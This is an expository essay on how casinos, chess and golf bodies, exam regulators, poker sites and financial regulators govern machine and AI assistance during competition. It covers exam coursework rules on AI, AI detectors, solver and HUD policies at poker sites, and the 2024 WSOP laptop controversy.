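# Rules on Machine Help in Competition, from Casinos and Chess to AI Agents

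## The kinds of machine help and the choices a rule must make

Machine help in competition is any device or software that supplies a competitor with information, calculation, physical performance or decisions. Casinos, chess federations, exam boards, sports bodies, poker sites and financial regulators have had to decide how much of it to accept, often after somebody had already used it. Their rules differ widely, even for something as ordinary as a phone.

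Whether someone may use a phone app that recommends the best next action depends on the activity. A UK exam candidate breaks the rules just by having the phone in the room, under JCQ's *Information for candidates* (2026), which sets common rules for the exam boards. A chess player found with the phone on their person normally loses the game, under FIDE's *The Conduct of the Players*, part of the international chess federation's laws. A golfer may use the app to read the distance to the hole but not to ask which club to use, under the R&A's *The Player's Equipment*, one of the rules of golf. Consulting the app at a Nevada blackjack table is a felony under the Nevada Legislature's *Crimes and Liabilities Concerning Gaming*. The ASA, Britain's advertising regulator, looked into one such app for online poker and found that some sites ban it during live play and others allow it. An investor may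 follow the app's suggestions, since ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, warns in *Using Artificial Intelligence for Investing* (2025) that such tools can be wrong but does not forbid anyone from following them.

The phone is the same in every case, so the differences must come from the contests and from the people who run them.

Four kinds of software recur in these disputes. An engine is a program that finds strong moves in a game such as chess. A solver computes a near-equilibrium strategy for a given poker situation, one that opponents can do little to exploit. Players call this strategy GTO, for "game theory optimal". A bot takes part in a contest or market without a person making each decision. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on its own or for a user. An AI agent that plays poker on its owner's account is also a bot, but a bot can be just a fixed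 script.

### Before the contest, during it, or in place of the competitor

Rule-makers mostly allow machine help during preparation. Golfers may use swing tips and club recommendations gathered before the round. The ASA accepted that the poker app GTO Hero had a legitimate use as a study tool, because it can replay a finished game and show where the player went wrong. Problems arise when a competitor consults the machine during play, which in poker is called real-time assistance.

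It can be hard to separate practice from help during play. In *High-Tech Casino Advantage Play*, Schnell-Davis imagines a customer who practises with a card-counting app in the casino's coffee shop, then switches the phone off before going to the tables. New Jersey's law covers devices used "in playing a game", so this customer is probably safe there. Nevada's law refers to obtaining "an advantage at playing any game", wording that is still in the statute. Practice gives an advantage, so on a literal reading the customer has committed a crime in Nevada. Schnell-Davis thinks the law should cover only use during play.

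A rule that distinguishes help before play from help during it must settle whether "before" refers to when the machine did its work or when the competitor looks at the result. At the 2016 main event of the World Series of Poker (WSOP), a player took from his pocket a paper chart of the hands worth betting everything on when chips run low. Whoever made the chart had finished the calculation long before, but the tournament director prohibited it because players may not consult tools during a hand, Card Player reported. In golf, by contrast, USGA's *Understanding the Rules of DMDs* (2023), a guide to distance-measuring devices from the American governing body, lets a player look up average club distances from earlier rounds during the current one and forbids only analysis of the current round's shots.

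A rule must also define "during." In golf it means the round. The WSOP bars charts and betting apps while a player is involved in a hand, and Burnham points out in *Contracts And Poker* that this seems to allow them between hands. PokerStars (2015), a large online poker site, chose a longer period and barred all but basic reference charts while a player had its software open.

A machine can also take the competitor's place. The British Gambling Commission's *Use of third party software* distinguishes a program that gambles automatically from "a human aided by third party software". Exam boards have long known the human version of this problem. JCQ's *Warning to candidates* (2026) forbids anyone to sit a paper in another candidate's name. With software, it is harder to tell help from replacement. A player who clicks whatever GTO Hero displays, hand after hand, is formally a human with an aid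 but contributes about as much to the decisions as the owner of a bot.

### What the machine supplies

Engineers had sorted automation by function well before most of these disputes. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can automate the four to different degrees. The paper was written for designers deciding what to automate, but a rule-maker can use nearly the same list (information, calculation, decisions, physical performance) to decide what a competitor must do alone.

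Golf's rule follows these divisions quite closely. A device may report distance and direction, which is information. It may not work out new club distances from the round's shots, which is calculation, or recommend a club or a line of play, which is a decision. The golfer also may not use an alignment device to aim the ball, since that takes over part of the physical performance. In exams, by contrast, candidates may use a calculator unless told otherwise, but need specific permission for a dictionary or a computer spellchecker. Nevada's statute bans help at the gaming table ranging from information to decisions. It covers devices that keep track of cards, analyse probabilities, project the outcome or analyse strategy.

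Whether help is allowed does not depend only on its type. A golfer may check a weather forecast for the wind speed but may not measure the wind on the course, although both provide information. The R&A's test is whether equipment "artificially eliminates or reduces the need for a skill or judgment" essential to the game, and judging the wind from where one stands is evidently such a skill.

### Three kinds of contest

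Exams, chess and golf test skill, and their organisers want the result to reflect the person's own ability. Help does damage when it supplies the knowledge or skill being tested, which examiners call the construct. A calculator ruins a test of long division but only saves time in a physics exam.

In blackjack and roulette, players bet against the casino. The casino sells bets at odds that leave it a margin and has no interest in finding out who plays best. A player who can predict the game takes that margin away, so even skill is unwelcome. In the late 1960s casinos tried to stop card counters, who keep track in their heads of which cards remain, but the courts sided with the counters. The Nevada Supreme Court reasoned that a counter "merely uses his mental skills" on information that every player has, as Schnell-Davis recounts. A hidden computer works on the same information, so this reasoning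 protected computers too, and casinos had to ask for a device law, which forbids gamblers to use or carry devices that give an advantage at casino games.

Market results matter to people who are not competing. Share prices guide companies that want to raise money and savers who have never placed a trade, and these people have little reason to care whether a person or a program did the arithmetic behind the prices. They can reasonably object to conduct that makes prices misleading or trading disorderly. Consistent with this, ESMA warns investors that public AI tools may rely on outdated information and have no duty to act in their interest, but it does not object on behalf of the trader on the other side of the deal.

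Some contests fit more than one of these categories. Poker is a test of skill with a wager attached, because players bet against one another while the site takes a fee. That may be part of why the sites disagree about the app. Exam grades resemble prices in that outsiders rely on them, in this case universities and employers. Using a machine's answers in an exam misleads those outsiders about the candidate, whereas using a machine's analysis in trading may improve the price.

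### The choices, roughly in order

A rule-maker has to state what the contest is for, decide which help counts, choose a form of rule, detect breaches, prove them, punish them, and revise the rule when the technology changes. Rule-makers do not always start with the purpose. Burnham, a law professor, examined the WSOP's 2025 rules on electronic devices by first asking what problem they were meant to solve. His answer was that each poker decision should be made by one person. He then found that the rules did not name the forbidden help until their fourth subsection, and left it unclear whether a paper chart was included.

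A rule must also decide whether some competitors may use help that is forbidden to others. Golf lets a player use otherwise forbidden equipment for a medical reason if the committee in charge finds that it gives no unfair advantage. Exam boards make access arrangements for some candidates.

The rule itself can take five forms:

- A ban, such as FIDE's on outside advice and unapproved devices.
- A cap. Golfers may carry 14 clubs; exam candidates must clear their calculator's memory and leave prepared programs outside.
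- Supply to all. Nevada exempts help that comes as part of an approved game, so that everyone at the table can have it.
- A separate event. Chess engines have championships of their own.
- Admission with rules of conduct. A British poker site may permit bots, but it must tell customers that they may be playing against one, and it must say so clearly if it runs bots itself.

The choice between a narrow and a broad rule depends heavily on what officials can see. Burnham observes that a narrow rule allowing some uses of a phone leaves officials guessing what is on the screen, while a broad rule removing all phones also prevents harmless uses. The WSOP used both, allowing devices conditionally for most of a tournament and banning them at the final three tables. In golf, a player may carry a phone capable of forbidden functions. The USGA keeps this narrow rule workable by treating the player as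 having used any forbidden reading that appears on, say, the player's watch, even if it went unseen.

That device also makes proof easier, and exam boards take it further. JCQ punishes possession whatever the candidate intended, whereas Nevada's prosecutors must show use, or possession with intent to use. FIDE lets an arbiter have a player's clothes and bags inspected in private, which can uncover a phone in a pocket. Inspection does not help much when an accomplice signals moves from the audience, because the player carries nothing to find. The best remaining evidence may then be the quality of the moves.

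Penalties vary even more than the rules. A golfer's first breach brings a penalty of two strokes or loss of the hole, and a second brings disqualification. In England, 545 of the 2,225 phone and smart-device cases in summer 2025 ended in disqualification from some or all qualifications, and another 1,240 ended in lost marks, according to *Thousands of students risk their qualifications by taking phones into exam hall* (2026), a notice from the exams regulator Ofqual. A second offence in a Nevada casino carries one to six years in prison. Schnell-Davis thought a felony conviction too harsh for someone who tries a card-counting app for fun, and preferred the approach of states that make a first offence a misdemeanour. This concern has some merit for exams too, where a rule that ignores intent will sometimes catch a candidate who forgot to empty a pocket.

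Golf has loosened its rules on devices. It once treated a compass as a breach, which ruled out most smartphones as distance devices because they had a compass installed, even if the golfer never opened it. The rule-makers permitted the compass in 2014, as the SCGA, a Californian golf association, explained to its members. Since 2019 the rules have allowed distance devices unless a course or committee opts out. Chess has tightened its rules. FIDE's *Changes of the article 11.3.b. of the Laws of Chess* records a 2014 ban on phones, communication devices and "any device capable of suggesting chess moves". The later wording covers every electronic device that the arbiter has not approved, so the federation does not have to predict new kinds of device.

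### When machines became good enough, and cheap enough

| Year | Setting | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Casinos | Edward Thorp's roulette computer, the first such device in Schnell-Davis's history |
| 1977 | Casinos | Teams with hidden blackjack computers win in Las Vegas, by Schnell-Davis's account |
| 1985 | Casinos | Nevada passes its device law |
| 1997 | Chess | IBM's Deep Blue beats the world champion, Garry Kasparov |
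| 2006 | Chess | A program on a desktop computer beats the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik |
| 2009 | Chess | Pocket Fritz 4, an engine on a mobile phone, wins a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw |
| 2009 | Casinos | Nevada regulators warn casinos about an iPhone card-counting app |
| 2014 | Golf | Smartphones become usable as distance devices, as the SCGA reports |
| 2015 | Poker | PokerStars restricts charts and other tools |
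| 2018 | Exams | Comparable records begin; phones and smart devices lead student offences in every summer exam series held since, by Ofqual's count |
| 2025 | Trading | ESMA warns the public about AI tools that suggest investments |

Machine help usually became a pressing problem for rule-makers when people could easily obtain and carry a capable machine, rather than when a machine first beat the champion. Deep Blue was too large to carry into a tournament hall, but twelve years later a phone could play well enough to win such a tournament, and any spectator or player might own one. Machines were good enough to help casino gamblers by the 1970s, but somebody had to build one and strap it to the gambler's body. When Schnell-Davis wrote in 2012, an iPhone app for the purpose cost $19.99, and free apps did much the same.

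A machine did not have to outplay people to be useful in golf or exams. A rangefinder helps a golfer though it cannot play golf, and a phone helps in an exam as soon as it can look something up or reach a friend. Professional trading firms had automated much of their work long before ESMA's warning, so the 2025 entry marks the spread of advice to ordinary investors. *Personal finance and AI* (Katanich, 2025) described them asking ChatGPT whether to buy. In poker, the price of advice had fallen to nothing. GTO Hero's advertisement, which the ASA's complainant saw in January 2025, promised free advice at every turn with no download.

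## Exams and the skill being tested

An exam board deciding whether to allow a machine has to ask whether the machine would do part of the construct, the knowledge or skill being tested. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick described two ways a test can fail to measure its construct. It can leave out part of the skill, or it can include something irrelevant that makes the test harder or easier for some people. If a physics exam bans calculators, good physicists who are slow at arithmetic lose marks for a skill the exam isn't meant to test. Allowing a chatbot in an essay exam makes it too easy, because people who cannot write essays can get high marks.

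### Calculators

In England, pupils taking GCSE maths, most of them aged 16, typically sit one paper without a calculator and two with one. They are supposed to learn both to do arithmetic by hand and to solve problems whose numbers are too awkward for that, so a single rule for every paper would neglect one of these skills. At A level, two years later, candidates may use a calculator in every paper, presumably because examiners by then take the arithmetic for granted.

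An exam board that allows calculators also has to consider which models to allow. JCQ tells candidates to check with their teacher. Clearing a calculator's memory prevents candidates from using it to bring in notes, but a candidate with a better model keeps some advantage. The College Board, which runs the SAT, an American university admissions test, addressed this when it moved the test to computers by building a graphing calculator into the software for the whole maths section. Every candidate now has access to a good calculator, though they may still bring an approved one of their own.

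The College Board also dropped the old SAT's no-calculator section. If American teenagers became worse at arithmetic by hand, SAT scores might not show it, and universities would find out when the students arrived. The failures of a calculator ban are easier to see, because examiners can tell from the working when a pupil chose the right method but got the long division wrong.

### Readers, scribes and software

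Exam boards have to be much more exact about which skill they are testing when a candidate is disabled. Disabled candidates are legally entitled to reasonable adjustments, as Ofqual's *Regulatory report* (2025) on access arrangements notes, but boards need not lower the academic standard. Under JCQ's *Access Arrangements and Reasonable Adjustments* (2025), no arrangement may give candidates credit for skills they cannot demonstrate.

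To apply this principle, JCQ has to decide which papers test reading. In GCSE English Literature, examiners assess the candidate's response to the text, so a helper may read the text aloud to a candidate who struggles with print. In the reading section of GCSE English Language, the helper may not read the text or the questions. Ofqual's *Specifications in relation to the reasonable adjustment of general qualifications* (2017) made this a binding rule for every assessment that tests reading ability.

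The candidate may use software to read the passage aloud, but not a human reader. JCQ reasons that a candidate working with a computer reader still meets the reading standard independently. A person might stress the important word or pause before it. JCQ has a similar concern about diagrams, because a human reader describing one would add their own interpretation.

This reasoning is less convincing for foreign languages. JCQ bars a human reader from reading the foreign text aloud because that would turn a reading task into a listening task. A computer voice has the same effect, but JCQ allows it. With a computer voice, someone who understands spoken Spanish but can barely read it could do well. The best defence of the rule is probably that software gives no hints and the candidate controls it. This protects the candidate's independence but does not show that they can read the language.

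The rule also works badly for some of the people it should help. JCQ gives the example of a deaf candidate who relies on lip-reading. She can't use a synthetic voice, and she isn't allowed a human reader where the paper tests reading. Instead, she gets up to 50% extra time and reads the text aloud herself, which may or may not make up for the lack of a reader.

Some limits apply within a single question. A helper may read a printed "356" as words, except when the question asks for the number in words. If a candidate with impaired vision asks how many sides a shape has, the helper may answer "five" but may not confirm that it is a pentagon. A reading pen, which scans a word and speaks it, must have no dictionary, thesaurus or data storage. In each case the candidate gets what other candidates can see on the page but must still work out the answer.

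When the help is with writing, boards can also allow it but withhold the marks it would earn. A candidate may dictate history answers to a scribe or to speech recognition software and receive full credit for the history, but they get no marks for spelling, punctuation or grammar unless they dictate those too. A candidate who types can earn those marks only with the spellchecker off. Foreign-language papers are stricter because spelling often shows the grammar, such as the tense of a verb. In these papers, candidates must spell out each word to a scribe and may not use predictive text or a spellchecker.

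JCQ also tries not to compensate anyone twice for the same difficulty. To qualify for 25% extra time, candidates with learning difficulties normally need two low scores for speed of working, and at least one must be 84 or below on a scale where the average is 100. A candidate who already has a computer reader cannot count a low score for reading speed as one of the two.

An exam does not have to allow a tool, such as a spellchecker in a spelling test, just because candidates will have it at work. JCQ (2026) removed references to workplace preparation from its guidance in March, explaining that the requirement is to reduce barriers so that candidates can show what they know.

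When a candidate gets too little help, their exam marks usually fall below the standard of their classwork. Too much help is harder to notice because an inflated grade looks like any other. JCQ's main safeguard is to require schools to show that an arrangement is the candidate's normal way of working and was not introduced just for the exam.

### Coursework and AI

Exam boards can keep AI out of an exam hall by controlling the equipment. They have much less control over coursework, or non-exam assessment, which students may write over weeks and partly at home. Ofqual's advice note *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (April 2026) describes the features that make an assessment vulnerable, but creates no new duties for exam boards.

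| Feature | More vulnerable | Less vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| What the student produces | Extended writing, digital images, audio or code | A live performance, a demonstration or a physical object |
| The task | General | Specific to a context, data set or problem |
| Time and place | Long, or without supervision | Short and supervised |
| Equipment | Devices with internet access | Paper |

Students have more reason to cheat when the work counts heavily towards a grade, but Ofqual points out that they may also use AI when an assessment matters so little that they see no harm in it. In subjects where people normally work with AI, students may misunderstand or dispute a ban.

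Each remedy can also cause problems. A very specific task may be harder for AI but make other kinds of malpractice more likely. Moderators who concentrate on spotting AI have less attention for the rest of their work. If the board cuts off the internet during a research project, students lose one of the main tools of research and cannot show the full range of research skills. This makes cheating harder but leaves part of the construct untested, which is the first of Messick's two errors.

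When using AI is part of the skill being tested, Ofqual accepts that access may be appropriate or even necessary. It suggests that exam boards set clear limits, decide how students should show what they did with the tool, and keep AI out of the parts of the assessment where it does not belong. A marketing course, for instance, could reasonably assess how well a student directs and corrects a chatbot, but it would still need another way to test whether the student understands marketing.

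When no effective or proportionate safeguard exists, the board may have to remove or replace the assessment. Ofqual has since moved towards doing this for two subjects. In March, its *Letter to awarding organisation chief executives about malpractice* (2026) asked for candidates and teachers to check more rigorously that coursework was the candidate's own. Dyson's *More 'scrutiny' of coursework plans to protect exams from AI* (2026) reported that by July the regulator was planning far more scrutiny of written coursework in reformed qualifications. In November, Ofqual's *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026) announced that it would soon propose changes to coursework in A level history and the three A level English qualifications. Ofqual's chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, wrote that it was becoming harder to establish reliably whether long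 pieces of unsupervised writing were entirely the student's own.

Bauckham did not claim that all coursework had this problem. A student who spends weeks researching a historical question learns skills that a two-hour exam cannot test. If a board replaced the project with a timed exam, it would record fewer AI cases, but its statistics would not show the loss of the research skills it had stopped measuring.

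### Allowing AI without rewarding it

For now, students in England may use AI in some coursework. JCQ's *AI Use in Assessments* (2025) requires them to name the tool, give the date, keep a copy of their questions and the tool's answers, and explain how they used the material. Unacknowledged use is malpractice if the work is no longer the student's own. A student who relies on AI to meet a marking criterion earns no marks for that criterion, even if they acknowledge using it.

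Exam boards use the same method for scribes, but it works less well for AI. Spelling has its own marks in a history exam, so an examiner can leave them out and keep the rest. A chatbot's suggestion about how to organise an argument can affect every page of an essay, so a teacher cannot easily subtract its effect. The rule also gives students a reason to hide the help, because they may lose marks if they declare it and will lose none if nobody notices.

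JCQ's published cases suggest that some students do not see where permitted help ends. One business student used ChatGPT because help from the teacher was "too infrequent", and argued that asking the software was no different from asking the teacher. The board gave zero for the affected parts. In another case, an A level art student translated research notes into English with the translation program DeepL, without realising that it used AI. The board gave zero for the component because the student had not acknowledged the tool and because it was no longer clear which ideas were the student's own. The first reason seems stronger, because translation mostly changes the words and an art course is not mainly a test of English prose.

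### What the malpractice figures count

Ofqual's *Malpractice in GCSE, AS and A level* (2025) gives the most recent national figures, for summer 2025:

| | Summer 2024 | Summer 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Student cases that ended in a penalty | 5,155 | 5,025 |
| Cases involving phones or other communication devices | 2,140 | 2,225 |
| Cases of plagiarism with AI | 85 | 100 |

Only about 0.3% of students received a penalty in 2025. The 2,225 device cases all ended in a penalty, so they exclude any reports the boards dismissed. Carrying a phone into the exam room is itself an offence, so the figure also does not show how many candidates used one to get an answer.

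AI misuse can be harder to detect than a ringing phone, because a finished essay may carry no trace of a chatbot. The 22-to-1 ratio of phone cases to AI cases therefore does not measure the relative size of the two problems. Schools also need not report AI misuse they discover before the student signs a declaration that the work is their own, so those cases never reach the boards. In its March letter, Ofqual acknowledged that few AI cases had been detected but that teachers were worried about the real extent of misuse.

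Vocational qualifications had more such cases. FE Week (2026) reported that AI accounted for 320 of 420 plagiarism cases in the latest year among those that count in school league tables. There were another 50 AI cases in functional skills, which are basic courses in English, maths and digital skills. Vocational courses' tendency to rely more on coursework could explain the difference, but so could closer checking.

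### What markers and detectors miss

Researchers can avoid the reporting problem by submitting AI work themselves. Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading described such a trial in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (2024). They entered 33 invented students for take-home exams in five psychology modules and submitted answers written entirely by GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The markers, who did not know about the trial, raised no concern about 94% of the submissions. On average, the AI answers scored about half a grade boundary above those of real students. Real students did better only in the third-year module.

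The university announced afterwards that it was moving away from take-home online exams. The trial covered one department and a model that is now very old, so its exact figures are a poor guide to results today. However, newer models write better, and there is no obvious reason an unaided marker would find their answers easier to spot.

Detection software is the usual alternative. As JCQ explains to teachers, language models tend to choose likely words, so a program can estimate how predictable a text is and treat high predictability as a sign of AI. But students can lower the predictability score by editing the chatbot's text, and the program can wrongly flag honest people who write in common phrases.

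The second error often affected people writing in a foreign language. Liang and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for an English-language test. On average the detectors labelled 61% of these human essays as AI-written, but they made very few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. After the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the test essays, the rate fell to about 12%.

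Detectors have improved since then. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that the best commercial program they tested produced almost no false positives or false negatives on medium and long passages. This is good evidence that the 2023 figures no longer describe the best tools, though schools may not use those tools. Even an accurate detector cannot show which of a student's ideas came from a chatbot if the student rewrote the output by hand. The share of accused students who are innocent also depends on how many students cheat.

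Ofqual tells exam boards to treat an AI detector's result as evidence, but never as the sole basis for a decision. In a GCSE Religious Studies case that JCQ describes, the examiner first noticed frequent American spellings and unusually sophisticated language in a typed script. A detector gave a high probability that AI had been used, but the candidate denied using it. An investigation found that the school had left the laptop connected to the internet, so the candidate could have used AI. The board removed the marks for that component. After the results came out, the school also reported that the candidate's grades did not fit their earlier attainment.

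That case is quite strong because the evidence from the examiner, the laptop and the school's records agreed. The board then ran the candidate's other papers through detection software and removed the marks for every component in which it found AI. JCQ's account doesn't mention an examiner suspecting those other papers, so this second step seems to have relied more on the software.

### Smart glasses, and AI switched off for everyone

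An answer copied out by hand from a pair of smart glasses leaves much less evidence to examine than a typed script. The poster that JCQ (2026) requires outside every exam room from September lists smart glasses alongside phones, with disqualification as a possible penalty. Kenney (2026), in *Ofqual must move 'fast' on smart tech cheating*, reported Bauckham's warning about such devices in June. Five months later, Bauckham told the boards to have staff trained by the summer 2027 exams to spot misuse of wearable technology, and said they could not rely on invigilators alone.

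Exam boards banned all watches in 2021, so invigilators don't have to tell smart watches from ordinary ones. They can't do the same with glasses, because many candidates need them to read the paper. A general ban on phones in schools, which Bauckham welcomed in an interview covered by Government Technology's *Cheating in exams with tech poses growing threat, warns Ofqual*, should make phones easier to keep out of the exam room, but it won't stop devices that look like something candidates are allowed to wear. If invigilators miss a pair of smart glasses, the case won't appear in the malpractice figures. Teachers might notice a result far above the candidate's usual work, but that is weak evidence of cheating if nobody found a device.

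Several Chinese AI companies disabled functions that could answer a photographed question during the country's university entrance exam in June 2025, The Guardian reported in *Chinese tech firms freeze AI tools in crackdown on exam cheats* (2025). More than 13 million students took the exam. Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi suspended photo recognition during exam hours, and Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao refused to answer questions about test papers.

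A shutdown like this works even if the invigilator misses the device, provided the candidate depends on one of the participating services. It would not stop a candidate from using a model stored on the device, or an accomplice outside from using another tool. It also takes the function away from millions of people who are not sitting an exam. China could limit the disruption because its candidates take the exam within a few days in June. GCSEs and A levels run for several weeks each summer, so the same measure in Britain would affect other users for much longer.

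## Online poker and the line between study and advice

Poker sites try to let players study with software but ban its help during play, much as exam candidates may revise with any machine but can't bring it into the exam room. The ban is hard to enforce because online players compete on a computer that can also run the forbidden program, usually at home with nobody watching.

### A bet the size of the pot

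Poker players bet on hidden cards, and a player who won't match a bet must fold and give up the pot. Suppose the pot holds $100, all the cards have been dealt, and Ann bets another $100. Ben's hand beats a bluff but loses to every strong hand Ann would bet.

When Ann bluffs, she risks $100 to win $100, so she breaks even if Ben folds half the time. If he folds more often, she can profit by bluffing with any hand. In equilibrium, Ben therefore calls or raises about half the time.

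Ben has to pay $100 for a chance at $200, the original pot plus Ann's bet, so he breaks even if he wins one time in three. He should always call if Ann is bluffing with more than a third of the hands she bets, and always fold if she is bluffing with less than a third. If she bluffs with exactly a third, he has nothing to exploit.

For a bet *b* into a pot *p*, the defender continues with *p*/(*p* + *b*) of hands and the bettor bluffs with *b*/(*p* + 2*b*) of the betting hands. For a half-pot bet, those fractions are two-thirds and a quarter. The formulas assume that a bluff never wins when called, which is roughly true only after the last card. Ben also can't use them to work out which half of his hands to defend, which is the difficult part. A solver does this by playing both sides against each other many times. After each round it shifts towards the choices that would have done better,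 until neither side can gain much by changing.

Learning all this the night before counts as study, but Ben breaks the rules of every large site if a program displays "call" while he is deciding, even though the answer is the same. PokerStars' *Third Party Tools and Services Policy Reference Guide* (2015) allowed a program to show Ben his pot odds, here two to one, which is the one-third figure in another form. It did not allow the program to change the colour of the text when the odds favoured a call, because that would interpret the number for him.

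One objection is that Ann loses the same money whether Ben remembers the solver's answer or reads it off a screen. The usual reply is that poker is supposed to test what players can remember and apply under pressure. There are also far too many situations to memorise, so someone who studies learns patterns and has to adapt them, while someone with live advice gets an exact answer every time. PokerStars was worried about players who would follow detailed material "blindly", and one sign it used to identify charts that were too advanced was that unrelated players using them would play very similarly. A ban on study would also be impossible for any site to enforce.

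### Pluribus, and what players can use now

Live advice matters more because poker programs play well. In 2017 the program Libratus beat four professionals at the two-player version of no-limit hold'em, the most popular form of poker. Its makers, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, then described Pluribus, a program for six-player games, in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019).

Pluribus learned by playing against copies of itself, without records of human games. This took eight days on one 64-core server and produced a rough strategy for the whole game. During play, the program searched a few steps ahead to improve on that strategy. Because opponents might not stick to one way of playing, the search modeled each of them as able to choose among four ways of continuing the hand.

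In the main test, Pluribus played 10,000 hands at a table with five professionals, each of whom had won at least a million dollars. Its win rate, corrected to remove some of the luck, was about 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets), which is high against players of this quality. The standard error was 2.5, so there was good evidence that Pluribus was ahead, but the size of its lead was quite uncertain.

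The cost matters more to a rule-maker. Pluribus's developers estimated that training it took about $144 of rented computing, and it played on two ordinary processors. Poker software has since become a consumer product. Subscription services such as GTO Wizard hold large libraries of solved situations and solve new ones in seconds. The best programs play the standard forms of no-limit hold'em better than any person, and customers can copy their answers without understanding them.

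Equilibrium play doesn't win as much as possible from bad players. Suppose Ann's records show that Ben folds to 70% of pot-sized bets. If the pot is $100, a bluff of that size wins $100 seven times in ten and loses $100 the other three, for an average profit of $40. Ann should bluff with every weak hand, far more often than in a solver's strategy for a perfect opponent. Displays of opponents' statistics are valuable because they provide the information she needs to do this.

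### What three operators allow

GGPoker, one of the largest sites, announced its present rule on 15 October 2026. As Walsh (2026) reported in *GGPoker Bans All Third-Party Poker Software After Security Incident*, players must close all outside poker software and automation tools before they start the site's own program. Red Star Poker's *Prohibited software during poker games* sets out the more permissive rules shared by sites on the iPoker network. PokerStars' guide is eleven years old, so it is more useful for understanding the reasoning behind such rules than for checking what that site allows today.

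| Kind of help | PokerStars (2015) | iPoker | GGPoker (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | Never | Never | Never |
| Real-time assistance | Never | Never | Never |
| Starting-hand charts | Basic ones at any time | Basic ones at any time | None in outside poker software |
| Solvers | With the client closed | With the client closed | With the client closed |
| Shared databases | Never | No hands gathered by watching others play | No outside database program while the client is open |
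| Displays of opponents' statistics | Numbers from the player's own hands | Allowed, without labels or changing displays | Only the site's built-in display |

PokerStars defined a basic chart as one or two tables that would fit on a sheet of A4, sorted by things like the player's cards and seat. It admitted that it could not enforce a stricter rule, since players could print the chart and keep it beside the keyboard. It also wanted beginners to have something to learn from. The limits applied to anyone with the client open because the site could not detect whether that person was playing.

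PokerStars treated small automation scripts similarly. The site let scripts use facts known before the deal, along with the size of the pot and the bets, but not the cards or what opponents had done. A player could set a key to bet 65% of the pot on the flop, the first three shared cards, but not to bet 70% or 50% depending on the suits of those cards. Scripts also could not fold the worst tenth of starting hands, even though almost any player would fold them. This test is fairly clear, because a programmer can check whether a script reads a forbidden variable without judging how clever the script is.

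### Why sites disagree about opponents' statistics

A heads-up display, or HUD, shows statistics beside each opponent's name, such as how often that person raises or folds. Its defenders can point out that it only counts what happened in hands the player saw, that anyone can buy one, and that it doesn't recommend anything. A careful player could keep the same records in a notebook.

PokerStars largely accepted this view, with limits. It let players see any number of raw statistics, but only from hands they had played themselves, plus up to 30 observed hands per session to get the display started. A shared database would have given them statistics on opponents they had never played. In 2015 the site also barred displays from sorting opponents into types or bringing up the statistic that fitted the current situation. If a display shows "folds to 70% of pot-sized bets" just as a player is considering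 one, it leaves her little to decide.

iPoker goes further. It removes colour markers that identify an opponent as a "fish" (a weak player) or a "reg" (a regular), along with badges and statistics that depend on a player's position at the table. GGPoker provides its own Smart HUD and permits no other, according to Patrickson (2026), in *GGPoker Third-Party Software Ban*. He wrote that the site never allowed outside displays, whereas Walsh described the October ban as ending its tolerance of them. Patrickson's site earns commission from GGPoker, but he cites the operator's own feature guide, so his account seems more likely to be right on this point.

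Professionals benefit more from the software even when everyone can buy it, because someone who plays thousands of hands a day collects far more data than someone who plays on Friday nights. A built-in display at least saves casual players from having to buy software, and the site decides what it shows. It also gives the site an advantage over outside software companies, so the site's preference for it isn't purely about fairness.

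Sites also care about casual players because site fees depend on busy games, and regulars need weaker opponents to win from. If the weaker players lose too fast, they stop depositing and fewer games run. Card Player reported that the site CoinPoker permanently banned several accounts in October 2025 for using software that chose seats automatically, which CoinPoker called "predatory assisted table selection". Such software finds weaker opponents for its owner but doesn't improve the owner's play. iPoker also bans it for everyone.

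This commercial interest often leads to rules that a fair-minded player would also want, such as a ban on bots. But commercial interest and fairness lead to different rules on study. Sites allow players to use solvers between sessions, even though solvers help strong players take money from weak ones, probably because a ban would be impossible to enforce and would annoy some of their best customers.

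GGPoker gave a different reason for its 2026 ban, arguing that it could not see or control how outside tools handled information. In late September, a security researcher revealed that attackers had been seeing opponents' hidden cards for about two years. Richards (2026) reported in *Superuser Scandal* that they had allegedly targeted around 30 high-stakes players. Jurojin, a supplier of poker tools, said an attacker had sometimes replaced its updates with a tampered version between June 2025 and January 2026, according to Miller (2026) in *GGPoker's Dec. 1 third-party tool ban*.

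Miller thought GGPoker was distinguishing software that reads the game from software that only moves windows, since general window managers remain legal. But Patrickson notes that two of the banned products, Jurojin and StarsCaption, mainly arrange tables and assign keys. The rule makes more sense as a way to keep poker-specific programs off the computer, whatever they do. It is easy to apply, but it also forbids some harmless tools.

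### The laptop beside the final table

Rules on machine help seemed easier to enforce in live poker, since officials can watch the players. In July 2024 Jonathan Tamayo won the main event of the World Series of Poker and its $10 million first prize, beating a record field of 10,112. Throughout the final table he walked over to friends in the audience between hands. One of them, the professional Dominik Nitsche, had a laptop that appeared in photographs to be running poker software, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *WSOP makes rule changes following last year's Main Event controversy*.

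The written rule applied only during a hand, and Jack Effel, the WSOP's senior official, later said that the group had broken no rules. Burnham was less sure that this settled the matter, because organisers had announced in 2023 that they could also penalise solver use in other situations, as he pointed out in Card Player. In 2024 they had apparently asked players not to use solvers anywhere in the tournament area. A general rule also let them act in the tournament's best interests, so they could have stopped Tamayo but did not.

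Past practice also supported Tamayo's side. Friends had long watched the delayed broadcast and told players what opponents had held in earlier hands. At the 2005 final table, Steve Dannenmann read advice to himself from index cards in the middle of a decision. Effel said that the WSOP had seen no problem before because everybody had the same tools. This equal access argument weakens when one finalist has two champions and a laptop a few steps away and another has only his family.

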